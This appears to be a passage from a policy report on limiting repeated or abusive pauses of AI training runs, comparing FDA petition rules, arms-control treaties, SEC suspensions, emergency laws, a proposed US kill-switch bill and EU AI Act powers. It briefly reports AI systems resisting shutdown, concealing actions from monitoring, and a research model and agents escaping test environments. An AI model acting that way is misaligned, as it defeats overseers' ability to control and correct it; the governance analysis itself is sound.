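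Shire disputed the FTC's account. It called the total an "exaggerated counting exercise" because the FTC had added filings in the petition to parallel comments that the FDA had invited from the public (FDAnews, *Shire Division Asks Court to Dismiss FTC Suit over Citizen Petitions*). The FDA's reply ran to 87 pages (Karst, 2012, *FDA Denies ViroPharma Citizen Petition and Approves Generic VANCOCIN*). That length may mean the arguments deserved a serious answer, but a company that wanted delay would also try to raise points that took a long time to answer.

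No court ruled on the merits of the dispute. The FTC sued in February 2017, nearly five years after the last filing and three years after the company sold the drug. It relied on a statute that lets it go straight to court only when a company is breaking the law or about to do so. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2019 because the conduct was long past, and the FTC did not appeal further. Tyler points out that suing earlier would also be difficult. The US constitution protects the right to petition the government, so the FTC might have to prove that a petition was a sham before the FDA had ruled on it.

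### Removing the reward for delay

Congress had already tried to make such petitions less useful. In 2007 one senator complained that "the simple act of filing a petition" automatically delayed a generic. That year Congress added section 505(q) to the main US drug law, too late to cover ViroPharma's 2006 petition. The text published by govinfo, the US government's document service, contains a rule against each of the main tactics:

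| Tactic | Rule in section 505(q) |
|---|---|
| Filing a petition to hold up approval | The FDA may not delay approval unless it reviews the petition and finds a delay necessary to protect public health |
| Prolonging the argument | The FDA must give its final answer within 150 days (180 before 2012), with no extension even if the petitioner agrees |
| Saving arguments for later | The petitioner must state under penalty of perjury when it learned the information |
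| Leaving out awkward facts | The petitioner must swear that it has included representative unfavourable data |
| Filing through someone else | The petitioner must name anyone paying for the petition |
| Filing with no real case | The FDA may deny a petition at any point if its main purpose is delay and it raises no valid issue on its face |

Under the last rule, the FDA cannot issue an early denial because of a bad motive alone. It still has to consider a valid safety concern from a company that is plainly trying to protect its profits. An AI regulator would need the same rule, since a malicious rival can be right that a model is dangerous.

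People disagree about how well section 505(q) has worked. In a correction on the page for its *Annual CDER Reports to Congress*, the FDA states that petitions delayed no approvals in fiscal year 2017 and mentions one 28-day delay the year before. Carrier (2018) argues in *Five Actions to Stop Citizen Petition Abuse* that petitions can still delay generics. Both could be right if the official count misses informal delays. The FTC says that the FDA generally answers a petition before it approves the generic or on the same day, so staff may wait for the answer without formally finding that a delay is necessary.

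The law does not seem to have discouraged companies from filing petitions against generics. Brand-name companies filed about 9 a year before it and about 16 a year in the first few years afterwards, although they may also have faced more generic competitors. RAPS (2016) quotes the FDA as saying that it met the deadline partly by taking staff off other work, including other citizen petitions. Many weak requests could therefore take staff away from a good one, even if none of them delayed a competitor.

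The Stop STALLING Act, the U.S. Congress' *S. 1095* (2025), would allow the FTC to seek fines for sham petitions. PolicyRisk puts the maximum fine at the filer's sales of the drug during the petition's review or $50,000 for each day of that review, whichever is greater. Under that formula, ViroPharma could have owed more than it earned from the delay. The bill was still waiting for action on the Senate floor in 2026, according to Modern Action's *Contact Congress about S. 1095*.

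### How two arms-control treaties handle abusive requests

Governments that negotiated arms-control treaties worried about the same kind of abuse between states. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, any member can request a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless the treaty's executive council votes to stop it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which countries began signing in 1996, would let members request an inspection after a suspected nuclear explosion, but its executive council would have to approve the request.

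| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Nuclear test-ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| If the council does nothing | The inspection goes ahead | The inspection does not happen |
| Votes needed | Three quarters of the 41 members (31) to stop it | 30 of the 51 members to approve it |
| Time to decide | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| Length of inspection | Up to 84 hours, unless both sides agree to more | Up to 60 days, with a possible extension of 70 |
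| Consequences of an abusive request | The council considers making the requesting state pay some of the cost | The council may charge the state for preparations, or suspend its right to request inspections or sit on the council |

The difference matters most when a council is divided. Suppose 60% of members vote against a request as unfounded. The chemical-weapons inspection would still go ahead, because blocking it takes three quarters of members, but the nuclear inspection would not, because only 40% support it. An abstention therefore helps the requesting state under the chemical-weapons treaty and the accused state under the nuclear one.

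The chemical-weapons council can stop an inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The shorter inspection has the easier procedure, which is sensible because a country can tolerate a few days of mistaken inspection more easily than several months.

Neither safeguard has faced a real test. No country requested a challenge inspection in the chemical-weapons treaty's first 28 years, even though the United States publicly accused other members of violations. The nuclear treaty has never entered into force, because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. Inspectors practised in Jordan in 2014, but the governments involved were cooperating, so the exercise could not show how a hostile government would use the procedure.

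The lack of chemical-weapons requests could mean that the safeguards deter abuse. It could equally mean that they deter honest requests, or that governments fear retaliation, do not want to reveal their intelligence, or prefer less confrontational methods. Without any requests to examine, we cannot tell these explanations apart. But the record does not support the fear that an easy procedure must lead to widespread harassment.

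A rival also has more to gain from requesting a pause than from requesting an inspection, because a pause stops the accused party's work. An inspection mainly threatens a country's secrets, and a factory can often keep working while inspectors are there.

### When penalties silence honest warnings

Penalties for abusive requests would also worry people who make honest requests. In the 100-run example, 73% of the runs that a good test flags are safe, so a regulator that fined everyone whose request turned out to be wrong would punish honest requesters nearly three times out of four. A fair penalty therefore has to depend on what the requester knew or concealed, not on whether investigators confirmed the danger.

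Even then, the regulator will sometimes misjudge motives. Suppose it wrongly judges 1% of honest requests abusive and imposes the $20 million fine from the earlier example. An honest requester then faces an expected fine of $200,000. A large company would hardly notice this, but it could deter a university researcher or a small non-profit that gains nothing from the pause from requesting one. Takáts found that banks report too much when the law punishes them only for failing to report. A regime that punished only mistaken warnings would push people to report too little, so more real dangers would be missed.

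A fine based on the requester's gain largely avoids this problem, because someone with no competing product has no gain to forfeit. The Stop STALLING Act partly takes this approach by basing the fine on the filer's drug sales. However, its alternative of $50,000 a day would come to $7.5 million over a 150-day review, whatever the filer's size. A court would first have to find that the petition was a sham, but the prospect of defending such a case might be enough to deter a small group from filing.

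Dismissing requests too quickly is also risky. Schmitt and Malecha (2025) studied how the FDA handled two citizen petitions about the abortion drug mifepristone, both filed by advocacy organisations rather than a competitor. They argue that the agency's failure to respond effectively gave courts an opening to overrule its scientific judgement when opponents of the drug sued. An AI regulator that rejected pause requests with a form letter might save time at first but later have to defend each rejection before a judge who knew much less about AI.

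### What this means for AI pauses

The Vancocin case is a good reason not to depend on penalties. The FTC had the company's internal documents and the unanimous vote of an expert panel, and it still recovered nothing. Proving that an AI company requested a pause in bad faith could be harder, because the company's critics and supporters would each have some evidence for their view of its motives. Making pause requests unprofitable from the start is more promising.

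A rival's profit from requesting a pause depends mostly on whether the request alone can stop a run. In the earlier example, a request with a 10% chance of causing a pause earned the rival $1 million on average. If every request automatically caused a 30-day pause, it would earn $14.5 million. The regulator should therefore make its own preliminary finding before ordering a pause, as section 505(q) requires the FDA to do before it delays a drug.

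But an AI regulator could not take 150 days to make that finding. A generic usually contains the same active ingredient as a drug that patients have taken for years, so the risk of letting approval continue is fairly small. If a half-trained model may be able to help design a pathogen, letting the run continue could be more dangerous than pausing it. As a compromise, the regulator could have two days to screen each request, with a short automatic stop only when the request includes a failed test from an independent auditor. A rival that could influence the auditor could still exploit the automatic stop.

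Some other rules in section 505(q) would transfer with little change. The regulator could require a company that asks for a pause on a competitor's run to disclose all its evidence at once, including results that favour the competitor, and to name anyone who paid for the tests. This would make it much harder to run five tests and publish only the failure. It would also stop a company from saving a second accusation for the week the first pause ended. An employee reporting anonymously could not safely meet all these conditions, so the regulator would need a separate confidential channel for whistleblowers.

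When states request pauses in each other's runs, the voting rule would have to prevent most misuse, because no regulator could fine the United States or China enough to deter it. Under a rule like the chemical-weapons treaty's, 12 allied countries could each request one 30-day pause and keep a rival's run stopped for 360 days. If they held 11 of the 41 council seats and refused to object, the other members could not block the requests. Under a rule like the nuclear treaty's, 22 of the 51 members could protect a dangerous run by not voting for a pause.

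A regime could let a request start a pause of a few days unless three quarters of the council objected, and require a majority to approve anything longer. A group of countries using requests to harass a rival would then gain a few days of delay from each request instead of 30. The group could still make requests one after another, so the council would have to treat requests from different countries as one if they relied on the same evidence.

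Another safeguard is a yearly quota on pauses, like the one on challenge inspections in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. This would stop endless requests, but a country's allies could use up the quota with weak requests and leave none for a serious warning. Limiting how many requests each country can make would avoid this, although a large alliance could still make more requests than a country acting alone.

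Suspending a state's right to make requests, as the nuclear treaty allows, is riskier still, because a government that has abused the procedure might later be the only one with intelligence about a truly dangerous run. That government could instead lose only the right to trigger an automatic stop. It could still submit evidence, which the regulator would have to check before ordering a pause.

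## Laws that limit repeated emergency measures

A regulator that screened out every dishonest request could still keep a pause based on an honest mistake going for too long. Officials with other emergency powers have prolonged measures this way, sometimes for years. Legislators have tried to stop them with various laws that cap the length or number of renewals, make officials wait before acting again, or require more votes or newer evidence. Each law has to distinguish renewing an old measure from adopting a new measure. Officials who want more time can exploit that distinction or use another law that has no limit.

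### Restraining orders that last 14 days

A US federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order telling someone to stop an activity before hearing that person's side. Rule 65(b), in *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)* of the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, requires the applicant to give specific, sworn facts showing that immediate and irreparable harm will occur before the other side can reply. The order must describe the harm and explain why the judge issued it without notifying the other side.

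The restraining order expires after at most 14 days. The judge can extend it for the same length of time if there is good cause, and must put the reasons on the record. The normal maximum is therefore 28 days, unless the restrained person agrees to more. The court must hold a hearing as early as possible on a preliminary injunction, an order that can last until the case ends. If the applicant does not pursue the injunction at that hearing, the judge must dissolve the restraining order.

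Rule 65(b) therefore limits how long a judge can restrain someone without a hearing, but not how long the restraint can last in total. An applicant with a strong case can keep the restraint in place for months by winning a preliminary injunction.

Courts classify an order by what it does, whatever the applicant or the judge calls it. In *Umar v. Eubanks* (2023), the plaintiff asked for a temporary restraining order but had already notified the other side, so the court treated the request as one for a preliminary injunction and denied it. In *Sampson v. Murray* (1974), a judge had extended an order that stopped a federal agency from dismissing an employee. The Supreme Court treated the overlong order as a preliminary injunction, which the agency could appeal, and overturned it. A judge gains little by renewing an order beyond the cap if a higher court will hold it to the stricter standard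 for preliminary injunctions.

Rule 65(b) does not define when a second order rests on a new ground, so judges have to decide. Another part of Rule 65 addresses false alarms by requiring applicants other than the federal government to put up money to compensate anyone the court later finds was wrongly restrained.

### A ten-day suspension that lasted a year

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, can suspend trading in a stock without a hearing "for a period not exceeding ten days". For decades it treated this as a limit on each order and issued one order after another. In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), the US Supreme Court ruled that the SEC could not extend suspensions this way.

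In November 1973 the SEC suspended trading in Canadian Javelin, apparently because the company had issued false press releases. The SEC renewed the suspension every ten days until January 1975, and trading then resumed for three months. The SEC suspended trading again in April 1975, after learning that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police were investigating alleged manipulation of the stock. It issued 37 consecutive orders, which stopped trading until May 1976.

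Samuel Sloan, who owned 13 shares and had traded the stock heavily, challenged the suspensions and argued the case himself. An appeals court dismissed his first challenge in October 1975 but left him free to try again after a hearing the SEC had offered him. The SEC did not hold the hearing, so he went back to court on 23 April 1976. Trading resumed nine days later, and the SEC said it had no plans for further suspensions.

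The Supreme Court decided the case anyway because suspensions like these would usually end before a court could review them, and the company's record made another one likely. A developer that challenged a 30-day AI pause would face the same timing problem.

All nine justices ruled against the SEC. Writing for six of them, Justice Rehnquist concluded that ten days was the maximum suspension for "any single set of circumstances", however many orders the SEC issued. He called suspending a stock without notice "an awesome power" that could devastate a company and its shareholders, so Congress would have to clearly authorize any extension. Elsewhere in the same law, Congress had required notice and a hearing for longer measures. Rehnquist read the ten days as time for the SEC to prepare those measures or to ask a court for an injunction.

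The SEC replied that if it found a second fraud 30 days after the first, it could suspend the stock again, and that if it found the second fraud on the tenth day, it could do so at once, with no gap. Since the law did not mention new evidence, the SEC argued that it could also issue a second order without any. Rehnquist was willing to assume that the SEC could act on a new threat, but he said this did not mean it could act again on the old one.

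The SEC also argued that injunctions took too long and that investors needed time to learn the facts. Rehnquist pointed out that the SEC had sought an injunction when it began the first series of suspensions. It could also publish what it knew after ten days and let investors judge for themselves.

Finally, the SEC pointed out that it had interpreted the law this way since 1944 and that a Senate committee had accepted the practice in 1963. But the SEC had never explained its legal reasoning in detail, and in 1975 another Senate committee had said that the SEC should use a different power for long suspensions, one that required a hearing.

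At the hearing, the SEC's lawyer gave three grounds for the second series: the alleged manipulation, a change of management and a failure to file reports. Rehnquist doubted that the change of management was a separate ground, because it was suspicious only in light of the alleged manipulation. Even if all three counted, 34 of the 37 orders were issued without a new ground.

This reasoning would help a court decide whether an AI pause was new or a renewal of an earlier one. Suppose a regulator pauses a run because the model seems able to help design a pathogen, then orders another pause because the developer's head of safety has resigned over the same finding. Under the test in *Sloan*, the second order would probably count as a renewal.

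However, as Justice Brennan noted in a separate opinion, the ruling left open whether the SEC could string suspensions together to meet "first one and then a different" emergency. An agency with three suspicions could act on them one at a time and get 30 days of suspension.

Brennan thought the SEC should have to give reasons for each order, because otherwise nobody could tell whether it rested on a new ground. The SEC had suspended trading in one security for 13 years. Nearly all its notices in the Canadian Javelin case repeated the same standard sentence. When it finally agreed to give Sloan a hearing, it required him to state under oath why its undisclosed conclusions were wrong, which Brennan called "obscurantism run riot".

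Justice Blackmun was less sure that every renewal was unlawful. He thought the SEC might sometimes need a second suspension, for example if it could not inform the public within ten days, but he thought a year of unexplained orders was far too much.

Blackmun's approach would leave courts to decide how many renewals were reasonable. The SEC's lawyer had defended a similar approach at the U.S. Supreme Court, saying that courts could consider the facts at each point in time. A justice asked him to imagine that a court had upheld the second suspension and the SEC had then ordered 18 more. Each renewal would differ so little from the last that the court would struggle to identify the one that went too far. A fixed cap avoids this difficulty, though it may end a suspension that is still needed.

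The SEC still orders ten-day suspensions, but their effects can last longer. If a stock trades outside the main exchanges, brokers generally cannot publish prices for it again until one of them has reviewed up-to-date information about the company. Congress later gave the SEC a separate power for market-wide emergencies and limited it to 30 calendar days, including extensions. The SEC used that power to ban short selling of financial stocks in September 2008 and ended the ban within three weeks.

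### A waiting period as long as the measure

The WTO's Agreement on Safeguards lets a government restrict imports temporarily when a sudden increase in them seriously harms a domestic industry. Under Article 6, a government may act on a preliminary finding if delay would cause damage that is hard to repair. This provisional measure can last up to 200 days while officials investigate. It should be a tariff increase, which the government must promptly refund if the investigation finds no serious harm.

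Article 7 allows a full measure to last four years. The government can extend it if a further investigation finds that the measure is still necessary and that the industry is adjusting. The total, including the provisional period, cannot exceed eight years for most countries. An extended measure cannot be stricter than the original was at its end.

The government must then wait as long as the earlier measure lasted, and at least two years, before restricting the same product again. A government that keeps using full measures can therefore restrict a product at most half of the time.

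An exception in Article 7 lets a government act again sooner after a measure of 180 days or less. It can introduce another short measure a year after the last one began, unless it has used such measures on that product more than twice in the previous five years. For example, it could restrict a product for 180 days starting each January from 2027 to 2029, but would then have to wait until 2032. The product would be restricted for 540 days in five years, or about 30% of the time.

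The waiting period applies to the product, whatever the reason for the restriction. Unlike the WTO's 365-day rule on repeated dumping petitions, it has no exception for changed circumstances, so a second surge in imports with a different cause would not shorten it. This makes it hard for a government to evade the rule by inventing a new reason. The same rule could do much more harm if applied to AI, because a regulator might have to ignore a second danger in a model it had already paused.

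The European Union's steel restrictions show how the limit works. The EU introduced a provisional measure in July 2018, replaced it with a full one in February 2019 and extended that in 2021 and 2024. The full measure would reach the eight-year limit in mid-2026. In October 2025 the European Commission proposed a stricter replacement that would let in about 47% less steel free of the extra duty and raise the duty on the rest from 25% to 50%. The Commission planned to do this by renegotiating the EU's tariff commitments, so the waiting period for safeguards would not apply.

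The United States had already avoided these limits in 2018, when it based new steel tariffs on a national-security law that doesn't limit how long tariffs can last. Both cases suggest that limiting one legal power does little if officials can get the same result with another.

### Raising the number of votes

South Africa's constitution requires more votes for later extensions of a state of emergency than for the first. Under section 37, a declaration lasts up to 21 days. The National Assembly can extend it for up to three months at a time, after a public debate. A majority of its 400 members (201) must support the first extension, and 60% (240) must support each later one. Courts can rule on whether the declaration and any extension are valid.

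In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a steeper version for the United States, as a response to terrorist attacks:

| Stage of the emergency | South Africa, section 37 | Ackerman's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Up to 21 days without a vote | A week or two without a vote |
| First approval | Majority, for up to three months | Majority, for two or three months |
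| Second approval | 60%, for up to three months | 60%, for two months |
| Third approval | 60% again | 70%, for two months |
| Later approvals | 60% each time | 80% each time |

Ackerman worried that politicians seldom want to end an emergency, because voters would blame them for the next attack. Under his proposal, the emergency would lapse automatically unless a growing share of the legislature actively supported it, so eventually just over a fifth of members could stop it by withholding their support.

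The weakness is that the required vote depends on elapsed time rather than the remaining danger. If 65% of a legislature correctly believed an emergency was still necessary, Ackerman's rule would end it at the third approval vote, even if the evidence had become stronger since the second. South Africa's rule would let it continue.

No South African government has used section 37 since the constitution took effect in 1997. When COVID-19 arrived in March 2020, the government declared a state of disaster under the Disaster Management Act instead. Such a declaration lasts three months, and a minister can then extend it by a month at a time without a vote in parliament. The government extended the declaration more than 20 times, until April 2022.

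Under section 37, an emergency of the same length would have needed eight extensions, the first passed by a majority and the other seven by 60%. The governing African National Congress held 230 seats, so it could have passed the first extension alone but would have needed ten votes from other parties for each of the rest. The government may have had a reason other than avoiding those votes for choosing a state of disaster, which was also the milder option because it does not allow a government to suspend constitutional rights.

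### Requiring new conduct

Britain's Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures Act 2011 takes a different approach, based on the evidence against one person. It lets the Home Secretary restrict where suspected terrorists live and travel and whom they contact, without a conviction. Before 2011 the government used control orders, which it could renew every year without limit, and some people spent more than four years under them.

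The 2011 Act limited a notice to one year, with one extension of a year. The Home Secretary could then impose another notice only if at least some of the suspected terrorism-related activity took place after the last notice came into force. Older evidence could still support the case.

Under this definition, conduct is new if it happened after the first notice began, even if it is the same kind of conduct as before. If a suspect contacted the same accomplice about the same plot a month into the first notice, that would count as new. A newly discovered document about a meeting before the notice would not, even if it was much better evidence. Under *Sloan*, by contrast, a second fraud could justify another suspension, but the continuation of the first could not.

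In early 2014 several notices reached the two-year limit and lapsed, as the Act required. But the restrictions might have kept someone who was still dangerous from doing anything new. In 2021 Parliament raised the limit for later notices to five years.

A paused training run creates a similar problem, because a model that isn't running cannot do anything new. But investigators could still find new evidence of what the model can do by testing a saved copy. A rule for AI pauses would therefore work better if it depended on when investigators obtained the evidence rather than when the model misbehaved.

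For repeated measures, the South African constitution requires more votes and the 2011 Act requires newer conduct, but neither requires stronger evidence. The closest example of a rising standard of proof is the move from a restraining order to a preliminary injunction, when a judge who acted on one side's sworn statement has to hear the other side before continuing the restrictions.

### Annual renewals that became routine

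Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, but renewal is very easy. Congress passed the Act after a Senate committee found that four declared emergencies were still in effect, one of them since 1933. To renew an emergency, the president publishes a notice in the 90 days before its anniversary saying that it will continue. The president needs no vote or new evidence and can renew an emergency any number of times.

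President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and later presidents had renewed it more than 40 times by 2025. More than 40 emergencies were in force that year.

Congress was supposed to provide a second check. The Act requires each house to meet every six months to consider ending each emergency, but for more than 40 years neither house voted on whether to end one. Congress could originally end an emergency without the president, but a 1983 Supreme Court ruling made that procedure invalid. Congress now needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end President Trump's emergency on the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions. In 2023 Congress voted to end the COVID-19 emergency, and President Biden signed the resolution.

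Most of these emergencies provide the legal basis for economic sanctions, which many members of Congress support, so the renewals do not prove that presidents have abused the Act. But they show that an expiry date has little effect when renewal is easy and letting a measure lapse is politically risky. An AI regulator would be in that position every time a pause was about to end, because it would be blamed if it let a run proceed that later caused a disaster.

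### The AI Kill Switch Act

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used an export control law to restrict foreigners' access to two AI models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. Anthropic said the department acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

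In Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the sponsors gave this awkward use of export law as one reason for the AI Kill Switch Act. They introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. The text that Lieu published, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system after a "covered incident". There are four kinds:

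- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- the system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Before issuing an emergency order under the bill, the Secretary would have to determine that an incident had already occurred. An order would therefore require firmer grounds than a provisional pause. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill for letting the government act on a "credible risk" of catastrophe, but that phrase appears only in the part about the shutdown tools that companies should have.

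The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and would have to obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days after receiving the order to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review it. If it disobeyed the order, it could owe up to $20 million a day. The bill covers only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a system, which equals 25 days of the maximum fine.

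These deadlines apply only to the company's challenge. The order itself would have no expiry date, so the Secretary would never need to renew it. The bill also doesn't limit further orders or bar the Secretary from basing several on the same incident. A company that fixed the fault after three months would be too late for either kind of challenge, and the bill has no procedure for asking the Secretary to lift the order.

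*Sloan* would be of limited help to that company, because the Court was enforcing a ten-day limit that Congress had written into the law. The company could better argue that the bill allows only action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, and that a shutdown stops being proportionate once the danger has passed. A court might agree, but the company would first have to persuade it to hear a late challenge.

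The bill would require the company to preserve the model's internal parameters and activity records so that investigators could later check the original suspicion. The Secretary would have to report each order and the reasons for it to Congress, but not whether the incident turned out to be real. Nonpublic information that companies submitted would also be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Outsiders might therefore know how many orders the government had issued but be unable to calculate what share of the incidents turned out to be real.

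The bill would have little effect on training runs, because the actions it lists concern a system's operation and its users, and it covers only companies that offer the system to others. A half-trained model would normally fall outside it, as would the internal research model that escaped from OpenAI's test environment in September 2026. The Secretary could update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, so the bill's reach might grow.

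It is unclear whether the bill would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Lieu's office says that it addresses the problems the attack caused. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and that the attack began in a test with an unreleased model. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming, one kind of testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, and that OpenAI's agents had left theirs. A court would have to decide whether the exclusion applies.

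In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If Congress does not, the bill will lapse and somebody will have to reintroduce it. Lieu would then be in a stronger position, because House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post on 18 November and will hold the majority from January.

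Computer Weekly reports that in May 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the British Parliament, backed amending a cybersecurity bill to let the government turn off data centres and AI models in a dire emergency.

### Interim measures under the EU AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to investigate providers of general-purpose AI models, require them to reduce risks and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Under Article 93 of the *EU AI Act*, the Commission may ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" in which the provider can offer commitments instead.

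A faster procedure came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) page. Article 5(3) of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows interim measures before formal proceedings begin. The Commission can keep a model off the market if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding (one that looks correct at first sight) that the provider has broken the AI Act.

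National authorities have a separate power over AI systems, the products that companies build with models. Article 79 of the 2024 text of the AI Act lets an authority provisionally restrict a system that breaks the rules if its operator has not fixed the problem in time. The authority must tell the Commission and the other member states.

| | AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | EU interim measures, Article 5(3) | EU national measures, Article 79 |
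|---|---|---|---|
| Required finding | A covered incident has occurred | Urgent risk and an apparent breach of the AI Act | A breach that the operator has not corrected |
| What officials can stop | Use of an AI system | Supply of a model in the EU | Supply or use of a system in one country |
| Time limit in the provision | None | None | None |
| Limit on repeating the measure | None | None | None |
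| Outside check | US appeals court | EU courts | Commission, if it or another country objects |

Under Article 79, other countries and the Commission normally have three months to object to a provisional measure. If any of them objects, the Commission decides whether the measure is justified; otherwise, the law treats it as justified. Inaction therefore makes an Article 79 measure harder to challenge, whereas a restraining order ends unless the applicant takes further action. A country with little interest in a small foreign company might easily let the three months pass without objecting.

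Article 5(3) sets no time limit, which is unusual for EU law. Under both EU competition law and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, interim measures must apply for a specified period, though the Commission may renew them as far as necessary. That period can be long, as in 2019, when the Commission imposed interim measures on the chipmaker Broadcom for up to three years. But officials must still decide whether to renew the measures when the period ends.

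A provider may also have to respond to an interim measure without seeing the evidence. Under the European Commission's regulation, the provider gets access to the Commission's file and at least 21 days to respond only after the Commission sends its preliminary findings, which happens after an interim measure. Other EU rules require a prompt hearing after an urgent measure, but the provider might know little more at that hearing than Sloan did.

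The Commission's regulation comes closest to a rule on repetition in Article 6, which covers reopening closed cases. The Commission can reopen a case if a provider breaks its commitments, if the earlier decision relied on misleading information or if the model's risks change significantly. Each is a reasonable definition of a new ground. However, the article lists them only as examples, so the Commission may be able to reopen a case for other reasons. It also does not have to wait before reopening one.

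Neither EU power clearly covers a training run. The AI Act's 2024 text exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. The Commission could keep a finished model from European customers, but the developer could argue that it was free to keep training the next one.

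## Three limits applied to AI pauses: a renewal cap, a cooling-off period and a rising standard of proof

Neither the US bill nor the EU's powers over AI limit repeated orders, so nobody has seen how such a limit would affect a training run. This section uses an invented example to illustrate where each limit might fail, with dates chosen to strain the rules.

### One developer, three flags

A hypothetical developer trains two models in one year. Model B is the successor to Model A and uses far more computation. Tests flag the developer's runs three times, and each time a regulator orders a 30-day pause that it can end early or renew.

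| | First flag | Second flag | Third flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 1 February | 1 April | 1 August |
| Run | Model A | Model A | Model B, with 15 days of training left |
| Suspicion | It can help design a pathogen | It can hack well-protected systems | It can help design a pathogen |
| Who asked for the pause | Country X | Country X | Country Y |
| Time investigators need | 20 days | 50 days | 75 days |
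| What they will find | Safe (the test was faulty) | Safe | Dangerous |

With no limits, the developer loses 145 days of training, 70 of them to false alarms, and the regulator stops the dangerous run.

Three flags in a year would not prove that the developer was careless. If five developers split the 100 runs in the earlier example equally, each would have about a 15% chance of at least three flagged runs. Even a developer whose 20 runs were all safe would have about an 8% chance.

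### A cap that the developer can wait out

Suppose the law allows one renewal, so no pause can last more than 60 days. The cap does not affect the first two pauses, but it ends the third on 30 September, when investigators still need 15 more days. Model B also needs 15 more days of training, so the developer finishes it on the day investigators learn that it is dangerous. If the developer had bought more chips during the pause, it could finish sooner.

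In this example, the cap shortens only the pause on the dangerous run. This is partly due to the numbers chosen, because if the 75-day investigation had cleared Model B, the cap would have saved 15 days without doing any harm. But a cap affects only the longest investigations, and suspicions that take longer to check are not obviously more likely to be wrong.

A cap helps by forcing a decision. Without one, an official who fears blame for releasing a dangerous model could keep renewing the pause without looking closely at the evidence. But the developer also knows the deadline and controls much of what investigators need. It could answer questions slowly or hand over incomplete records, since every lost day brings the restart closer. The regulator could exclude such days from the 60 days, though the two sides would then argue about who had caused each delay.

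A cap could require a fuller hearing, as US courts do when a temporary restraining order runs out, rather than release the run automatically. For example, the pause might end after 60 days unless an independent panel found that the model was more likely than not to be dangerous. If the investigation had raised the probability of danger from 27% to 60%, Model B would stay paused. If the probability had fallen to 10%, the panel would have to release it. Yet if a disaster did 100 times as much harm as a pause, a further 30 days that prevented a 10% chance of disaster would prevent ten times as much expected harm as they caused. The panel would therefore need a lower standard than "more likely than not", or the law would have to accept some bad releases.

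### A cooling-off period with a known end

With a cooling-off period instead of a cap, the regulator must wait 180 days after a pause ends before pausing the same developer's work on the same ground. Investigators clear Model A of the pathogen suspicion on 21 February, so the regulator cannot order another pathogen pause for that developer until 20 August. It can still order the April pause, which is based on hacking, but not the August one. Model B finishes training on 16 August, four days before the waiting period ends.

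The developer would have known about this gap since February and could have planned Model B around it. In 180 days it could complete two 90-day runs. The developer would do best to schedule the work most likely to fail a pathogen test just after investigators had cleared an earlier model of the same suspicion. A short false alarm could therefore help the developer more than it hurt.

A cooling-off period is much better at preventing harassment. If Country X wanted only to delay Model A, it could ask for another pathogen pause whenever the last one ended. A few successful requests could delay the run for months, and penalties for bad faith are hard to enforce. With a cooling-off period, Country X would get one 20-day pause on that ground and then have to wait before requesting another.

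The waiting rule could bind the country that requested the pause, instead of the regulator. Country X would then be unable to request another pathogen pause for 180 days, but Country Y could still request one for Model B. Country X's allies could get around the rule by taking turns making requests. To prevent this, the regulator would have to refuse any request that relied on evidence it had already examined.

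### An exception for new evidence

Most people would want an exception to the cooling-off period for new evidence. Model B's failed test would qualify, because nobody could have tested Model B in February. The regulator could then pause Model B on 1 August, which would avoid the cooling-off period's worst failure.

However, new evidence is easy to produce. In the 100-run example, the test wrongly flags 5% of safe runs. Someone who retested Model A every month with fresh questions would have about a 46% chance of getting at least one failure in a year, even though the model is safe, and each failure would literally be new evidence.

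The regulator should therefore consider passed tests as well as failed ones. A run that fails its only test has a 27% chance of being dangerous, but one that fails one independent test and passes two has only about a 0.4% chance. Real tests of the same model often share the same mistakes, so the two passes would lower the probability by less than this. The exception could require that the evidence as a whole make danger at least as likely as it seemed when the last pause began. Repeated testing of Model A would rarely meet that condition. Model A's results would have little bearing on a decision about Model B, a different and more capable model.

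### What counts as a repeat

Any limit on repetition also depends on what the regulator counts. The third flag in the example could count as a first, second or third:

| Unit of counting | Second flag counts as | Third flag counts as | How someone could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | Second | First | The regulator pauses every run that a large developer starts |
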